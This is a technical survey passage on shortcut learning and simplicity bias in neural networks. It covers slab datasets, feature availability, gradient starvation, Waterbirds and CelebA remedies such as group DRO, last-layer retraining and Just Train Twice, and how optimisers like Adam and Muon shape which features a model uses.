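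A single pass over the data is weak evidence of what a network will rely on at the end of training. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) study the final network when it has one infinitely wide hidden layer. They assume that the inputs are independent given the label, that one input separates the classes with a wide enough gap, and that training converges. Under these assumptions, the network depends only on that input, no matter how many other inputs could separate the classes with a non-linear boundary.

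This network is also a max-margin classifier, with the margin measured relative to the size of the network's weights. A classifier that used all the features would keep its boundary farther from the data, but bending the boundary around a slab requires larger weights. Morwani and colleagues also tested networks on ordinary photographs, including Waterbirds. The networks depended on only a few directions in the input, although the remaining directions contained enough information for another network to classify well.

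### When the simplest feature is less accurate

In the digit-and-photograph images, both features predict the label equally well, and simplicity bias determines which one the network uses. Shah and colleagues also tested whether networks would still prefer the simpler feature when it was less accurate. They placed 10% of the examples, regardless of label, at random in the gap around the linear feature's threshold, so that the best rule using this feature was right 95% of the time. Each of the other 49 features was a 7-slab feature that completely determined the label. Networks trained on the 7-slab features alone reached about 100% accuracy on new data.

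With the noisy linear feature included, networks of six sizes scored between 94% and 95% on new data, even after a search over 180 combinations of training settings for each size. Randomising the linear feature reduced their accuracy to chance. Unlike in Colored MNIST, the lowest-risk rule here does not use the simpler feature, and the networks failed to learn that rule even without any distribution shift.

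The networks' training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, higher than the linear feature alone allows, so they had memorised most of the examples that would be misclassified using that feature. A classifier in Puli and colleagues' task also kept an imperfect feature by memorising the exceptions. A simple rule with a list of exceptions therefore came close, after all, to matching the training error of rules that use the 7-slab features.

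A common remedy, training several networks separately and combining their predictions, helped only when the networks learned different features. When all the features were 5-slab features, different networks learned different ones, and combining ten networks raised accuracy from about 75% to about 95%. When there was one noisy linear feature, every network learned it and misclassified the same examples, so combining them did not help. Morwani and colleagues had more success by training each new network on what remained of the input after removing the directions that earlier networks used. Their combined networks withstood random noise much better.

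The other remedy is *adversarial training*, in which the network trains on inputs that an attacker has changed to do the most damage within a size limit. Shah and colleagues gave networks ten 5-slab features with narrow gaps between the classes and ten 7-slab features with wide gaps. A boundary using all the features could withstand changes of size 0.62, and one using only the 5-slab features could withstand 0.30. Adversarial training worked for changes up to about 0.25, but the networks still ignored the 7-slab features. Above 0.30, where they would have needed those features, training failed and accuracy stayed at 50%.

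Starting from a network that had already learned to classify by 7-slab features helped somewhat. When training continued with a linear feature added, the network kept using the 7-slab features but came to use the linear feature as well. If training started instead from weights halfway between the trained network's and random ones, the network could switch to the linear feature entirely.

### Predictivity and availability

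Simplicity, in Shah and colleagues' sense, is only one property that makes a feature easy to use. In Puli and colleagues' task, the shortcut's boundary was no simpler than the stable feature's, but the shortcut had ten times the scale. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) covers both cases by distinguishing a feature's *predictivity*, how often it indicates the right label, from its *availability*, how easily a model can extract it from the input.

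They built datasets in which they could set predictivity and availability separately. Each example starts with two numbers, a core feature and a shortcut. Both are normally distributed, with a positive average in one class and a negative average in the other, so the sign of either number can be used to predict the label, though not perfectly. Moving a feature's averages farther from zero raises its predictivity. They then embed both numbers in a 100-dimensional input, where they can make one feature more available than the other in two ways. *Amplification* multiplies a feature by a constant. *Nesting* passes it through a random network with one or more layers, whose effect the model has to undo.

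Some use of the shortcut is correct in these data. If the core feature is right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, with a correlation of 0.6 within each class, the optimal rule gives the shortcut about 0.4 times the weight of the core feature. Hermann and colleagues therefore compare each model with the optimal rule. They score a classifier's *reliance* as +1 if it follows only the shortcut and −1 if it follows only the core feature, and define

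shortcut bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the optimal rule

When the two features were equally predictive, deep networks preferred the more available one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they preferred it even when it was less predictive, with a bias of 0.53 in one such case. Nesting the core feature more deeply had a similar effect. Deeper networks had a larger bias on the same data.

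Linear models showed little bias. When a feature is multiplied by 64, the best linear rule can make the same predictions by dividing that feature's weight by 64. The linear classifier of Puli and colleagues did favour an amplified shortcut, but it also had hundreds of noise inputs it could use to memorise the minority examples. Hermann and colleagues' inputs contain only the two features, and with these a single hidden layer of non-linear units was enough to produce a clear bias.

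They explain the difference with the neural tangent kernel, which also determines how fast a very wide network learns each feature. With a linear activation, the kernel has a single eigenfunction, a fixed weighted sum of the two features, so changing a feature's availability changes the size of the network's output but not its shape. With ReLU units, there are two eigenfunctions, one linear and one curved, and changing the availability alters their mixture. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product a·μ, where a is the feature's amplification and μ is the distance of its class averages from zero.

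For features that are right 90% and 85% of the time, μ is 1.28 and 1.04. By this formula, a ReLU network leans toward the less predictive feature once its amplification is 1.24 times that of the other. In the experiments on depth, the ratio was 64. The formula gives the direction of the bias but not a useful estimate of its size, because it relies on a quadratic approximation of the kernel and on tightly clustered data, and the difference between the two features first appears in the ninth derivative of the measure used.

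In images, a feature can become more available by covering more pixels. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours encoded the shortcut and the core feature, and trained a ResNet-18 to classify the pictures. When the circle had four times the area of the square, the network was biased toward the circle even when it was less predictive. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the animal does, which may partly explain why classifiers use them.

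Hermann and colleagues then tested Waterbirds, keeping the bird's predictivity at 99% while they varied the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds shown against the wrong background fell much faster than it would for an optimal classifier. The result was similar for faces, when the network had to predict the label "attractive" and smiling was the other feature. They conclude that the background is more available than the bird. This conclusion adds little on its own, because they use "availability" to mean whatever makes a model use a feature more than its predictivity warrants.

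Changing the pictures gives better evidence. The networks relied more on the bird when it was larger, when patches of the background were missing, and when the background was grey, blurred or noisy. These changes also affected a network pretrained on ImageNet, although pretraining reduced its reliance on the background.

The digit-and-photograph images do not separate these forms of availability. The two halves have the same area, but a white digit on black has strong contrast and varies little within a class, so amplification, as well as simplicity, may favour it. The artificial slab data are therefore better evidence that the number of linear pieces matters.

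### Gradient starvation

*Gradient starvation*, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018), is an early explanation of why a network that learns the easier feature first then fails to learn the other one. Under the logistic loss, each example's gradient is scaled by a factor that shrinks as the example's margin grows, from 0.5 at a margin of zero to 0.007 at a margin of 5. Once the network can use the digit to classify every image with a large margin, the gradients are too small for it to learn much about the photographs.

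*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two interlocking crescents of points, one for each class. When the crescents overlap slightly in the horizontal direction, so that no straight line separates them, a network with 500 hidden units learns a curved boundary that follows their shape. When they are shifted slightly to leave a gap of 0.1, the same network learns a nearly straight boundary and does not use the vertical direction. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser all failed to restore the curve.

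Their formal definition compares final states. Let s₁ be the strength of one feature in the training data and z₂ the trained network's response to another. The first feature starves the second if

dz₂/d(s₁²) < 0,

which means that strengthening one feature lowers the final response to the other. They prove that this happens for two features that occur together in the same examples, if s₁ is the larger strength. The squared penalty that Puli and colleagues later used to control margins comes from this analysis. It stops the margins from growing, so the gradient does not run out, and on the crescents it brought back the curved boundary.

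The proof assumes that the kernel stays fixed during training, so the network cannot develop new features. Hermann and colleagues add that "strength" combines predictivity and availability, so it does not show which of the two is responsible.

### Three phases of learning on the exclusive-or task

LaBonte and Muthukumar study how the causal and shortcut features compete in a network whose features change during training. In their task, the label depends on whether the first two of d inputs differ (their exclusive-or), and the third input is the shortcut. The minority's share of the examples is λ. A hidden unit with input weights w and output weight a contributes a·max(0, w·x) to the score, where x is the vector of inputs. All weights start small and random.

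1. *The signs align.* For a unit with positive a, raising its weight w₃ on the third input makes it respond more to examples that are mostly positive, which lowers the loss. For a unit with negative a, lowering w₃ has the same benefit. Training therefore pushes w₃ toward the sign of a. Units that start with the wrong sign pass through zero, and after a very short time the two signs agree in every unit.

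2. *The shortcut grows exponentially.* The push on w₃ is proportional to a, and the push on a grows with w₃, so the two reinforce each other. The weights on the exclusive-or pattern also grow by a constant factor per step, but in addition to this growth w₃ receives a steady push that is about √d times larger than theirs. This phase takes on the order of (ln ln d)/η steps, where η is the learning rate. By its end, the network's prediction is simply the third input on almost every example.

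3. *The gradients shrink.* The majority now has a margin of about +γ and the minority one of about −γ. Up to constant factors, each step changes w₃ by η·w₃·(1 − λ − 1/(1 + e^(−γ))). For a very small λ, the bracket falls from 0.5 at γ = 0 to 0.007 at γ = 5. The shortcut still grows, but very slowly, and this phase takes up most of the training time.

During the third phase, the true rule is at a disadvantage for two reasons. First, majority examples contribute little gradient, as in gradient starvation. The second reason is specific to the exclusive-or, for which a linear function of the first two inputs is useless. A ReLU unit is linear except at the threshold where it switches on, so it can learn the pattern only from examples on which those two inputs determine whether it switches on. Once w₃ is large, the third input determines this for almost every example.

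The theorem puts bounds on the accuracy for each group after about (ln d)/η steps. For a sufficiently large constant C, with probability at least 1 − d^(−C),

accuracy on the majority ≥ 1 − d^(−C),
accuracy on the minority ≤ d^(−C).

The condition that λ must vanish faster than 1/ln d comes from the formula for the third phase. The proof follows the network until γ reaches about ln ln d, when the bracketed term in that formula is approximately 1/ln d − λ. If λ were larger than 1/ln d, the shortcut would already have begun to shrink. This limit on λ falls slowly as d grows, from 0.22 for 100 inputs to 0.07 for a million. The theorem doesn't cover what happens if training continues for much longer.

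### When the minority share stays constant

If λ does not shrink with d, w₃ stops growing when γ reaches ln((1 − λ)/λ). For a minority of 10% this is ln 9, or about 2.2. Each minority example then contributes nine times as much to the gradient on w₃ as a majority example, the same balance at which the background weight levels off in the four-point version of the cows and camels example. Some loss remains at this point, and the model can reduce it only by using the true rule.

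LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse an idealised version with a single hidden unit. While the shortcut stays at its balance point, the weight on the exclusive-or pattern grows exponentially at the rate

R = 2λ(1 − λ)·ln((1 − λ)/λ)

If that weight starts at 0.001, it overtakes the shortcut's weight after about 18 units of time for a minority of 10%, 84 for a minority of 1%, and 570 for a minority of 0.1%. A rarer minority therefore delays learning of the true rule but does not prevent it.

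They have no proof for full networks, but their simulations are consistent with this account. With 100 inputs and a large enough minority, the network eventually classified both groups perfectly, although some hidden units kept the shortcut. The units that learned the exclusive-or had little weight on the third input, and there were more of these units when the minority was larger.

The digit-and-photograph images include no minority in which the digit and photograph disagree, so once the digit has reduced the loss, no training example penalises a network for ignoring the photograph. Longer training may make matters worse. In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) prove that when a network's initial weights are small, its influential hidden units gather early in training around a few directions, whose number does not depend on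 the network's width. For data with an exclusive-or pattern and no shortcut, they show that simplicity bias becomes stronger late in training, under an assumption about convergence that they checked by experiment. They infer that a network trained to a very small loss may be harder to adapt to a new task than one from the middle of training. Their experiments on digits paired with photographs supported this.

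### Simplicity bias as a reason why networks generalise

A large network can fit even randomly assigned labels, so on ordinary data a vast number of rules would give it zero training error, and many of them would fail on new examples. A common explanation of why trained networks usually avoid the bad rules is that they are biased toward simple ones. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) summarises two results that support this explanation. Valle-Pérez and colleagues showed that the mapping from a network's weights to the function it computes is biased toward simple functions, which are therefore likely even before training. Teney and colleagues trained networks with different degrees of simplicity bias and found that building in a preference for simplicity improved performance on image tasks. The 2025 paper adds that the role of the bias varies between kinds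 of image task.

*Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), a study of large forecasting models, calls simplicity bias more of a "design goal" than a bias. Most design choices it examines improve some results at the expense of others, but it does not treat simplicity as such a trade-off. It notes that transformers, the networks behind language models, typically learn patterns that involve few inputs before those that involve many. The exclusive-or network does the same when it learns a single input before a pair.

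Pezeshki and colleagues accept part of this argument. If the dominant feature stays the same between training and use, starving the weaker features keeps the network from overfitting to them. Whether the bias helps therefore depends on whether the simple feature is stable.

Shah and colleagues object that earlier work praised simplicity bias in settings where every useful feature was simple, so the bias could do no harm. Their noisy linear feature is a clear counterexample, since it lowered the networks' accuracy by about five percentage points even on data from the training distribution. But they built that dataset to bring out the problem, and they only hypothesise that shortcuts in real data tend to be simple. The background experiments of Hermann and colleagues give that hypothesis some support, although they mostly varied how much of the picture the background filled and how clearly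 it showed, rather than the number of pieces in the decision boundary.

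## Birds on land and water, where features are learned but not used

Shah and colleagues' randomisation test showed that their networks relied on the digit and not on the photograph joined to it. The test could not show whether a network had failed to learn the difference between a car and a truck, or had learned it and given it too little weight. Changing the last layer may be enough to correct the weighting, but if the network never learned this stable feature, the whole network needs different training.

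Much of the evidence on this question comes from the Waterbirds dataset, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of one collection of photographs and pasted them onto scenes from another, showing either water (an ocean or a lake) or land (a bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl are labelled "waterbird", and all other species are labelled "landbird". In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background. In the test set, each kind is split equally between the two backgrounds, so there are enough examples of the combinations that are rare in training to measure accuracy on them.

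The table gives the number of training images in each group and the test accuracy of a network trained by ERM. Kumar (2026) measured the accuracy in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*.

| Group | Training images | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 99.7 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 77.8 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 57.3 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 93.6 |

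A rule that looked only at the background would be right for 95% of the training images. Sagawa and colleagues' own ERM network fitted every training image and reached 97.3% on test images weighted like the training set, but only 60.0% on its worst group. Unlike in Colored MNIST, the lowest-risk rule doesn't need the shortcut, because the species determines the label. (A few labels are wrong, as Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, point out.)

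CelebA, the other standard test, consists of celebrity photographs, with hair colour (blond or not) as the label and gender as the shortcut. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men, and ERM scored 94.8% on average but 41.1% on its worst group.

### Minimising the loss of the worst group

ERM minimises an average in which each group counts in proportion to its size. The 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the total, so a network can do badly on them at almost no cost. *Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) replaces the average over groups with a maximum:

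ĥ ∈ argmin [ max over g of R̂_g(h) ], over all h in H

Here R̂_g(h) is the average loss on the training examples in group g. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group, increases it when that group's loss is high, and multiplies the group's gradients by it.

Group DRO minimises the largest group loss, which makes little difference if the network can fit every training example. All the group losses are then close to zero, so a network trained by ERM already minimises the largest one. With standard settings, group DRO reached 76.9% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds and had no advantage over ERM on CelebA.

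Sagawa and colleagues therefore increased the penalty on the weights so that the network could no longer fit every training example. On Waterbirds, they raised it to 10,000 times its usual strength. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose to 84.6%, while ERM's fell to 21.3%, because the penalty prevented the network from memorising the exceptions and fitting them in another way would have done little to reduce the average loss.

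Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and test. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a tuned constant. This term is about eight times as large for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land, so training has to lower the waterbirds' loss further before another group has the highest adjusted loss. The change raised worst-group accuracy to 90.5%, and a wider search over settings raised it to 91.4%. Sampling all groups equally often instead gave 88.0%.

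### Removing the background

Group DRO retrains the whole network, so its success does not show whether the ERM network had learned the bird's features. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this more directly in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* by showing trained networks the same birds on a plain grey background. They varied how often bird and background matched in the training data.

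| Training images | Worst group, ordinary test images (%) | Worst group, birds on grey (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Backgrounds match 50% of the time | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Backgrounds match 95% of the time | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Backgrounds always match | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

Without the background, all four networks recognised the birds about equally well, including the one trained with no minority examples. On ordinary images, the score for each class was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. A misleading background therefore seems to outweigh the bird in the total score without interfering with how the network recognises it.

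The network in the last row, trained only on grey backgrounds, had no correlation between bird and background to learn, yet its worst-group accuracy on ordinary images was about as low as that of the network trained on the 95% correlation. Some of the errors on Waterbirds may therefore come from unfamiliar or distracting backgrounds rather than from a learned shortcut, the usual explanation for low worst-group accuracy.

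### Refitting the last layer

A classification network usually ends in a linear layer. The earlier layers turn the image x into a list of features e(x), and the last layer computes a score w·e(x) + b. If e(x) contains the information needed to recognise the bird, some other w will use it. Kirichenko and colleagues' method, *deep feature reweighting* or last-layer retraining, looks for such a w in four steps:

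1. Train the whole network by ERM on the ordinary, imbalanced training set.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the others, so that the features no longer change.
3. Take held-out images with known groups. Keep all of the smallest group and a random sample of the same size from each of the others.
4. Fit a new linear layer to the features of these images by logistic regression, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.

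They repeated the last two steps with ten different samples and averaged the resulting weights. The table compares worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets. Just Train Twice, which uses early mistakes to find the minority, is explained below.

| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds (%) | CelebA (%) | MultiNLI (%) | CivilComments (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
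| Just Train Twice | Tuning | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Group DRO | Training and tuning | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | Last layer and tuning | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |

Changing one layer was thus about as effective as group DRO on three of the four datasets. But it lowered average accuracy, from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds, because the background helps on most images that resemble the training set.

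In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) then refitted the last layer of networks trained in different ways. On the worst group of Waterbirds, refitting raised ERM's accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1%, while group DRO's went from 90.6% to 90.0%. Refitting improved the best group DRO networks on only one of the datasets where they tried it, and the test images in that dataset came from later years. Group DRO therefore seems to help mainly by weighting the features better, and its features are no better than ERM's.

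LaBonte and others reported that refitting could help even if the held-out set had the same imbalance as the training set, which made it less clear why refitting works. Hill and colleagues, including LaBonte, first suspected that gradient descent's implicit bias toward the max-margin classifier explained the benefit. But the refitted layer was still far from that classifier after ten times the usual number of steps, and the margins hardly predicted group accuracy.

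They then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples in both stages, from 0.05 to 1, while keeping the amount of data fixed. Refitting gave significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. Some of the earlier gains on Waterbirds arose because the researchers had used half of the validation set, in which the groups are better balanced.

Balancing the groups also fits the analysis of Nagarajan and colleagues, because groups of equal size have no statistical skew. The method discards majority examples instead of repeating minority ones, so both groups should also contain similar numbers of hard examples, which would reduce the geometric skew.

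### Where the features come from

These experiments on Waterbirds started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that includes many birds. Izmailov and colleagues skipped ERM training on Waterbirds and fitted only a last layer to the pretrained features. This gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.2%, compared with 92.9% with ERM training on Waterbirds. With a larger network and more pretraining data, accuracy was 94.0% without that training and 94.3% with it. A network that started from random weights was not competitive. Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence that ERM learns stable features in the presence of a shortcut, because the pretrained network already has most of the features it needs.

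Training mattered more on the other datasets, which included satellite images and chest X-rays. Across dozens of networks, those with higher average accuracy generally had higher worst-group accuracy after refitting, except on the X-rays. Izmailov and colleagues saw no clear difference between convolutional networks and vision transformers. Pretraining had a large effect, while weight penalties had a small one. On CelebA, training without a penalty gave the lowest worst-group accuracy before refitting and the highest after it, so the penalty affected how the network used its features more than which features it learned.

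Erasing a random block of each training image, a common way of varying the images, made the features worse and lowered the refitted accuracy on Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues suspect that this pushes the network towards learning the background, because the block often covers the whole bird but rarely the whole background.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, trained a network by ERM on several environments, froze its features, and fitted a linear layer using labelled data from those environments and the test environment. They call this "cheating", because a real user would not have labelled test data. The cheating layer beat the best existing methods by 10 to 15 percentage points and usually came close to a whole network that was also trained with labelled test data. A cheating layer on pretrained features alone did not do well, so ERM had learned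 something useful from the training environments.

That result shows that a good last layer exists, but not how to find it without data from the test environment. Rosenfeld and colleagues proposed whitening the features separately in each environment before fitting a common classifier. This matched or exceeded the accuracy of earlier methods. Holstege and colleagues report that their form of whitening can also improve last-layer retraining.

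### When the features are inadequate

Refitting cannot recover a feature that the earlier layers never computed. Kirichenko and colleagues tested for this failure by training a small network, without pretraining, on images that join a digit to a second picture. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, the network still learned the second picture well enough for refitting to come close to the best possible accuracy. When the match was perfect, refitting still worked if the second picture was another digit or a piece of clothing, but it worked less well for photographs of cars and trucks. The evidence for missing features is thus strongest in settings close to the one Shah and colleagues studied, where a perfect shortcut is much simpler than the stable feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof, in which a shortcut suppresses the true rule, also requires a very small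 minority.

The amount of noise in the features also matters. According to the theory in *Freeze then Train* (2022), ERM learns the stable feature well only if that feature leaves much less of the label unexplained than the shortcut does. Waterbirds meets this condition because the bird determines the label, while the background disagrees with it 5% of the time. In Colored MNIST, shape disagrees with the label more often than colour does, so the condition fails.

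In other cases the features are present but incomplete. Kirichenko and colleagues tried to make an ImageNet network rely less on texture by refitting its last layer on images with altered textures. When shape and texture conflicted, the share of images that the network classified by shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, while a network trained entirely on the altered images reached 81.4%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on medical data and found that it could improve results for the worst-performing groups but remained susceptible to shortcuts.

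Even a successful refit leaves the shortcut in the frozen features. Izmailov and colleagues trained a linear layer to identify the background from a Waterbirds network's features, and its worst-group accuracy was above 91%. Fitting a new classifier to the same features on biased data may therefore bring the shortcut back. More generally, *BiasFlow* (2026) notes that high worst-group accuracy does not guarantee that a network's features are invariant to the shortcut.

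The need for group labels is a more practical limit, because someone has to suspect a particular shortcut and mark it in the held-out images. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tried to generate such labels automatically by clustering explanations of a network's predictions. The labels for minority groups were often poor, with accuracy as low as 20%, and the method produced no reliable labels for hair colour in CelebA.

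### Using early mistakes to find the minority

*Just Train Twice* avoids group labels in the training set by assuming that a network learns the shortcut before it fits the exceptions. If so, the training images it misclassifies early on should come mostly from the groups on which the shortcut fails. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, turn this assumption into two stages:

1. Train a network by ERM for a limited number of passes and collect the training images that it gets wrong.
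2. Train a second network by ERM, with each of those images repeated many times.

On Waterbirds, the method worked well when the first network trained for 40 to 60 passes over the data. Its errors are less informative about the groups if it trains for too few passes, and there are none to collect if it trains so long that it memorises the minority examples.

Liu and colleagues used the true groups to check the assumption. The errors on Waterbirds included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, which were 16 times as common among the errors as in the training set. Landbirds on water were seven times as common. But by these figures, slightly more than half of the errors were waterbirds on water, where the shortcut gives the right answer. Liu and colleagues think the first network misclassified them because waterbirds are the rarer class. Removing them from the repeated images lowered the final worst-group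 accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, so the method works partly by correcting an imbalance between classes. Swapping each repeated image for a random one from the same group made almost no difference, so the result depended on how many images each group contributed, as in Hill and colleagues' experiments on the last layer.

The method still needs some group labels to choose its settings. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. A small labelled set is enough, however, since Waterbirds accuracy was 86.9% with only 119 labelled validation images.

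### Training without any group labels

Researchers have recently tried to remove this last requirement. Kumar used a fully trained network to find the minority images, so he had no early stopping point to choose. He blurred each training image and flagged it if the predicted label changed. This flagged about 70% of the images in both minority groups, but only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. He then trained a new network with the flagged and unflagged images of each class equally represented. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when he used the true groups.

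Kumar's explanation is that the network had memorised the minority images one by one, which makes those predictions fragile. But blur removes the details of the bird and leaves the colour of the background, so a network that had learned both features would change its answer on the same images too. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, and it covers only one dataset and a single run.

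*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* introduces a method that changes the training set without changing ERM. An ordinary difficulty score mostly reflects the background, so a bird that is easy to recognise gets a high score if it appears against an unusual background. The method therefore trains two networks to score the shortcut and the stable feature separately.

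The first network is deliberately biased. After each pass through the data, image i receives the weight

λᵢ = exp(−ℓᵢ / median loss),

where ℓᵢ is its current loss. Images that fit the shortcut have low losses early on, so they gain influence and strengthen the bias. The second network then trains with the logarithm of the first one's predicted probabilities added to its own scores. Where the shortcut already gives the right answer, the combined loss is small and there is little left to learn. Where it gives the wrong answer, the second network has to overcome it by using the bird. An image's two difficulty scores are its average losses under the two networks during training.

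The selection starts with images that were hard for the biased network, which should be mostly minority images. It fills the remaining places with majority images that cover the whole range of difficulty for the second network. For Waterbirds, the final set has about 480 images, 10% of the total. The two minority groups contain 240 images, so a perfect selection would be half minority and half majority.

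The table compares ERM trained on this selection with ERM trained on other sets. Each result is an average over three runs. UrbanCars-B is another image dataset with known shortcuts.

| Training set for ERM | Waterbirds, worst group (%) | Waterbirds, average (%) | UrbanCars-B, worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 81.2 | 98.0 | 66.0 |
| Random 10% | 62.2 | 96.7 | 51.1 |
| Hardest 10% by a single score | 88.1 | 89.5 | 28.5 |
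| 10% selected with two scores | 91.9 | 92.8 | 84.3 |
| Random 10%, balanced using group labels | 92.7 | 93.7 | 84.0 |

On Waterbirds, a single difficulty score achieves most of the improvement in worst-group accuracy. Using two scores helps much more clearly on UrbanCars-B, where choosing the hardest images gives far worse results than using all of them. On both datasets, the method performs similarly to random selection balanced with true group labels, so the benefit again seems to come largely from balance. Some of the loss in average accuracy probably comes from discarding 90% of the images, since training on all of them with balanced groups gave 90.0% accuracy on the worst group and 98.2% on average.

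Selecting a training subset can also do harm if nobody measures accuracy for each group. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) compared existing selection methods on ten datasets and found large differences in worst-group accuracy even where average accuracy was similar.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare. ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds ranges from 57.3% in Kumar's experiment to 81.2% in the table above, where training weights both classes equally, so a 20-point improvement over one baseline may be less impressive than a 10-point improvement over another. *SAGE* (September 2026) still uses last-layer retraining's 92.9% as a reference for methods with group labels, although Izmailov and colleagues had reached 97.2% in 2022 by refitting the last layer of a larger pretrained network.

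## One dataset and three optimisers

The remedies for Waterbirds changed the training images, the weight of each group or the last layer. Changing only the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight updates, can also change which feature a model uses. Gradient descent, Adam and Muon can all bring the same training loss close to zero, but they take different paths, so they can lead to different rules when many fit the data.

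### The update rules

Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, write the three rules in a common form. Let W be one of the model's weight matrices, G the gradient of the loss with respect to it, and η the learning rate. The subscript t counts steps. Gradient descent is then

Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − η·Gₜ

Each weight moves in proportion to its own gradient, so a weight on a large input moves faster than a weight on a small input. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples. It is usually combined with momentum, where each step follows a running average of recent gradients.

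Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

Mₜ = β₁·Mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)·Gₜ
Vₜ = β₂·Vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)·Gₜ²
Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − η·Mₜ / (√Vₜ + ε)

The square, the root and the division apply to each weight separately. Adam also corrects both averages for having started at zero. The constant ε, 10⁻⁸ by default in PyTorch, prevents division by zero. If a weight's gradient stays about the same from step to step, M is close to G and √V is close to the absolute value of G, so their ratio is close to +1 or −1. Adam therefore moves all weights by roughly equal amounts, however different their gradients are. Without the averaging and ε, it becomes *sign descent*, which uses only the sign of each gradient.

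Muon works on the matrix as a whole. A standard decomposition writes the averaged gradient as a sum of simple patterns,

Mₜ = s₁·u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂·u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Here the vectors v are input directions at right angles to one another, the vectors u are output directions at right angles to one another, and the positive numbers s, the *singular values*, give the strength of each pattern. Muon replaces every singular value with 1:

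Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − η·(u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …)

Adam equalises movement across individual weights, while Muon equalises it across directions. Muon approximates the decomposition because computing it exactly at every step would be slow. Theoretical papers mostly analyse either a simplified Muon or the exact version without momentum, which is called *spectral gradient descent*.

### Five features

A linear model with five inputs is enough to separate gradient descent from Adam. Suppose that every training input equals y·(3, 1, 1, 1, 1), where y is the label, +1 or −1. The number of size 3 is a shortcut and the four numbers of size 1 are stable features. All five agree with the label on every example, so there is no minority group. Every example has the same margin,

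3w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄ + w₅,

and any weights that make this positive classify the training data perfectly.

The gradient of the logistic loss is always a multiple of (3, 1, 1, 1, 1). Starting from zero, gradient descent therefore keeps its weights in the ratio 3 : 1 : 1 : 1 : 1 from the first step. Scaled to a margin of 1, they are (3, 1, 1, 1, 1)/13, which is the max-margin solution that gradient descent approaches on separable data in general. Sign descent changes every weight by the same amount at each step, so all five stay equal. Scaled to a margin of 1, each is 1/7.

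Now let the shortcut change sign while the stable features keep theirs. The margins become

gradient descent: (−9 + 4)/13 = −5/13
sign descent: (−3 + 4)/7 = +1/7

Gradient descent gets every such example wrong and sign descent gets every one right, although the data, model and loss are the same.

The result for sign descent also holds for Adam. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* that, for linear logistic regression, Adam with ε = 0 approaches the classifier with the largest margin relative to its *max-norm*, the size of its largest weight. Gradient descent does the same for the Euclidean norm. The Euclidean norm favours putting most of the weight where the input is largest. Under the max-norm, once one weight has reached a certain size, raising the others to that size doesn't increase the norm, so the solution tends to use every feature that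 adds to the margin.

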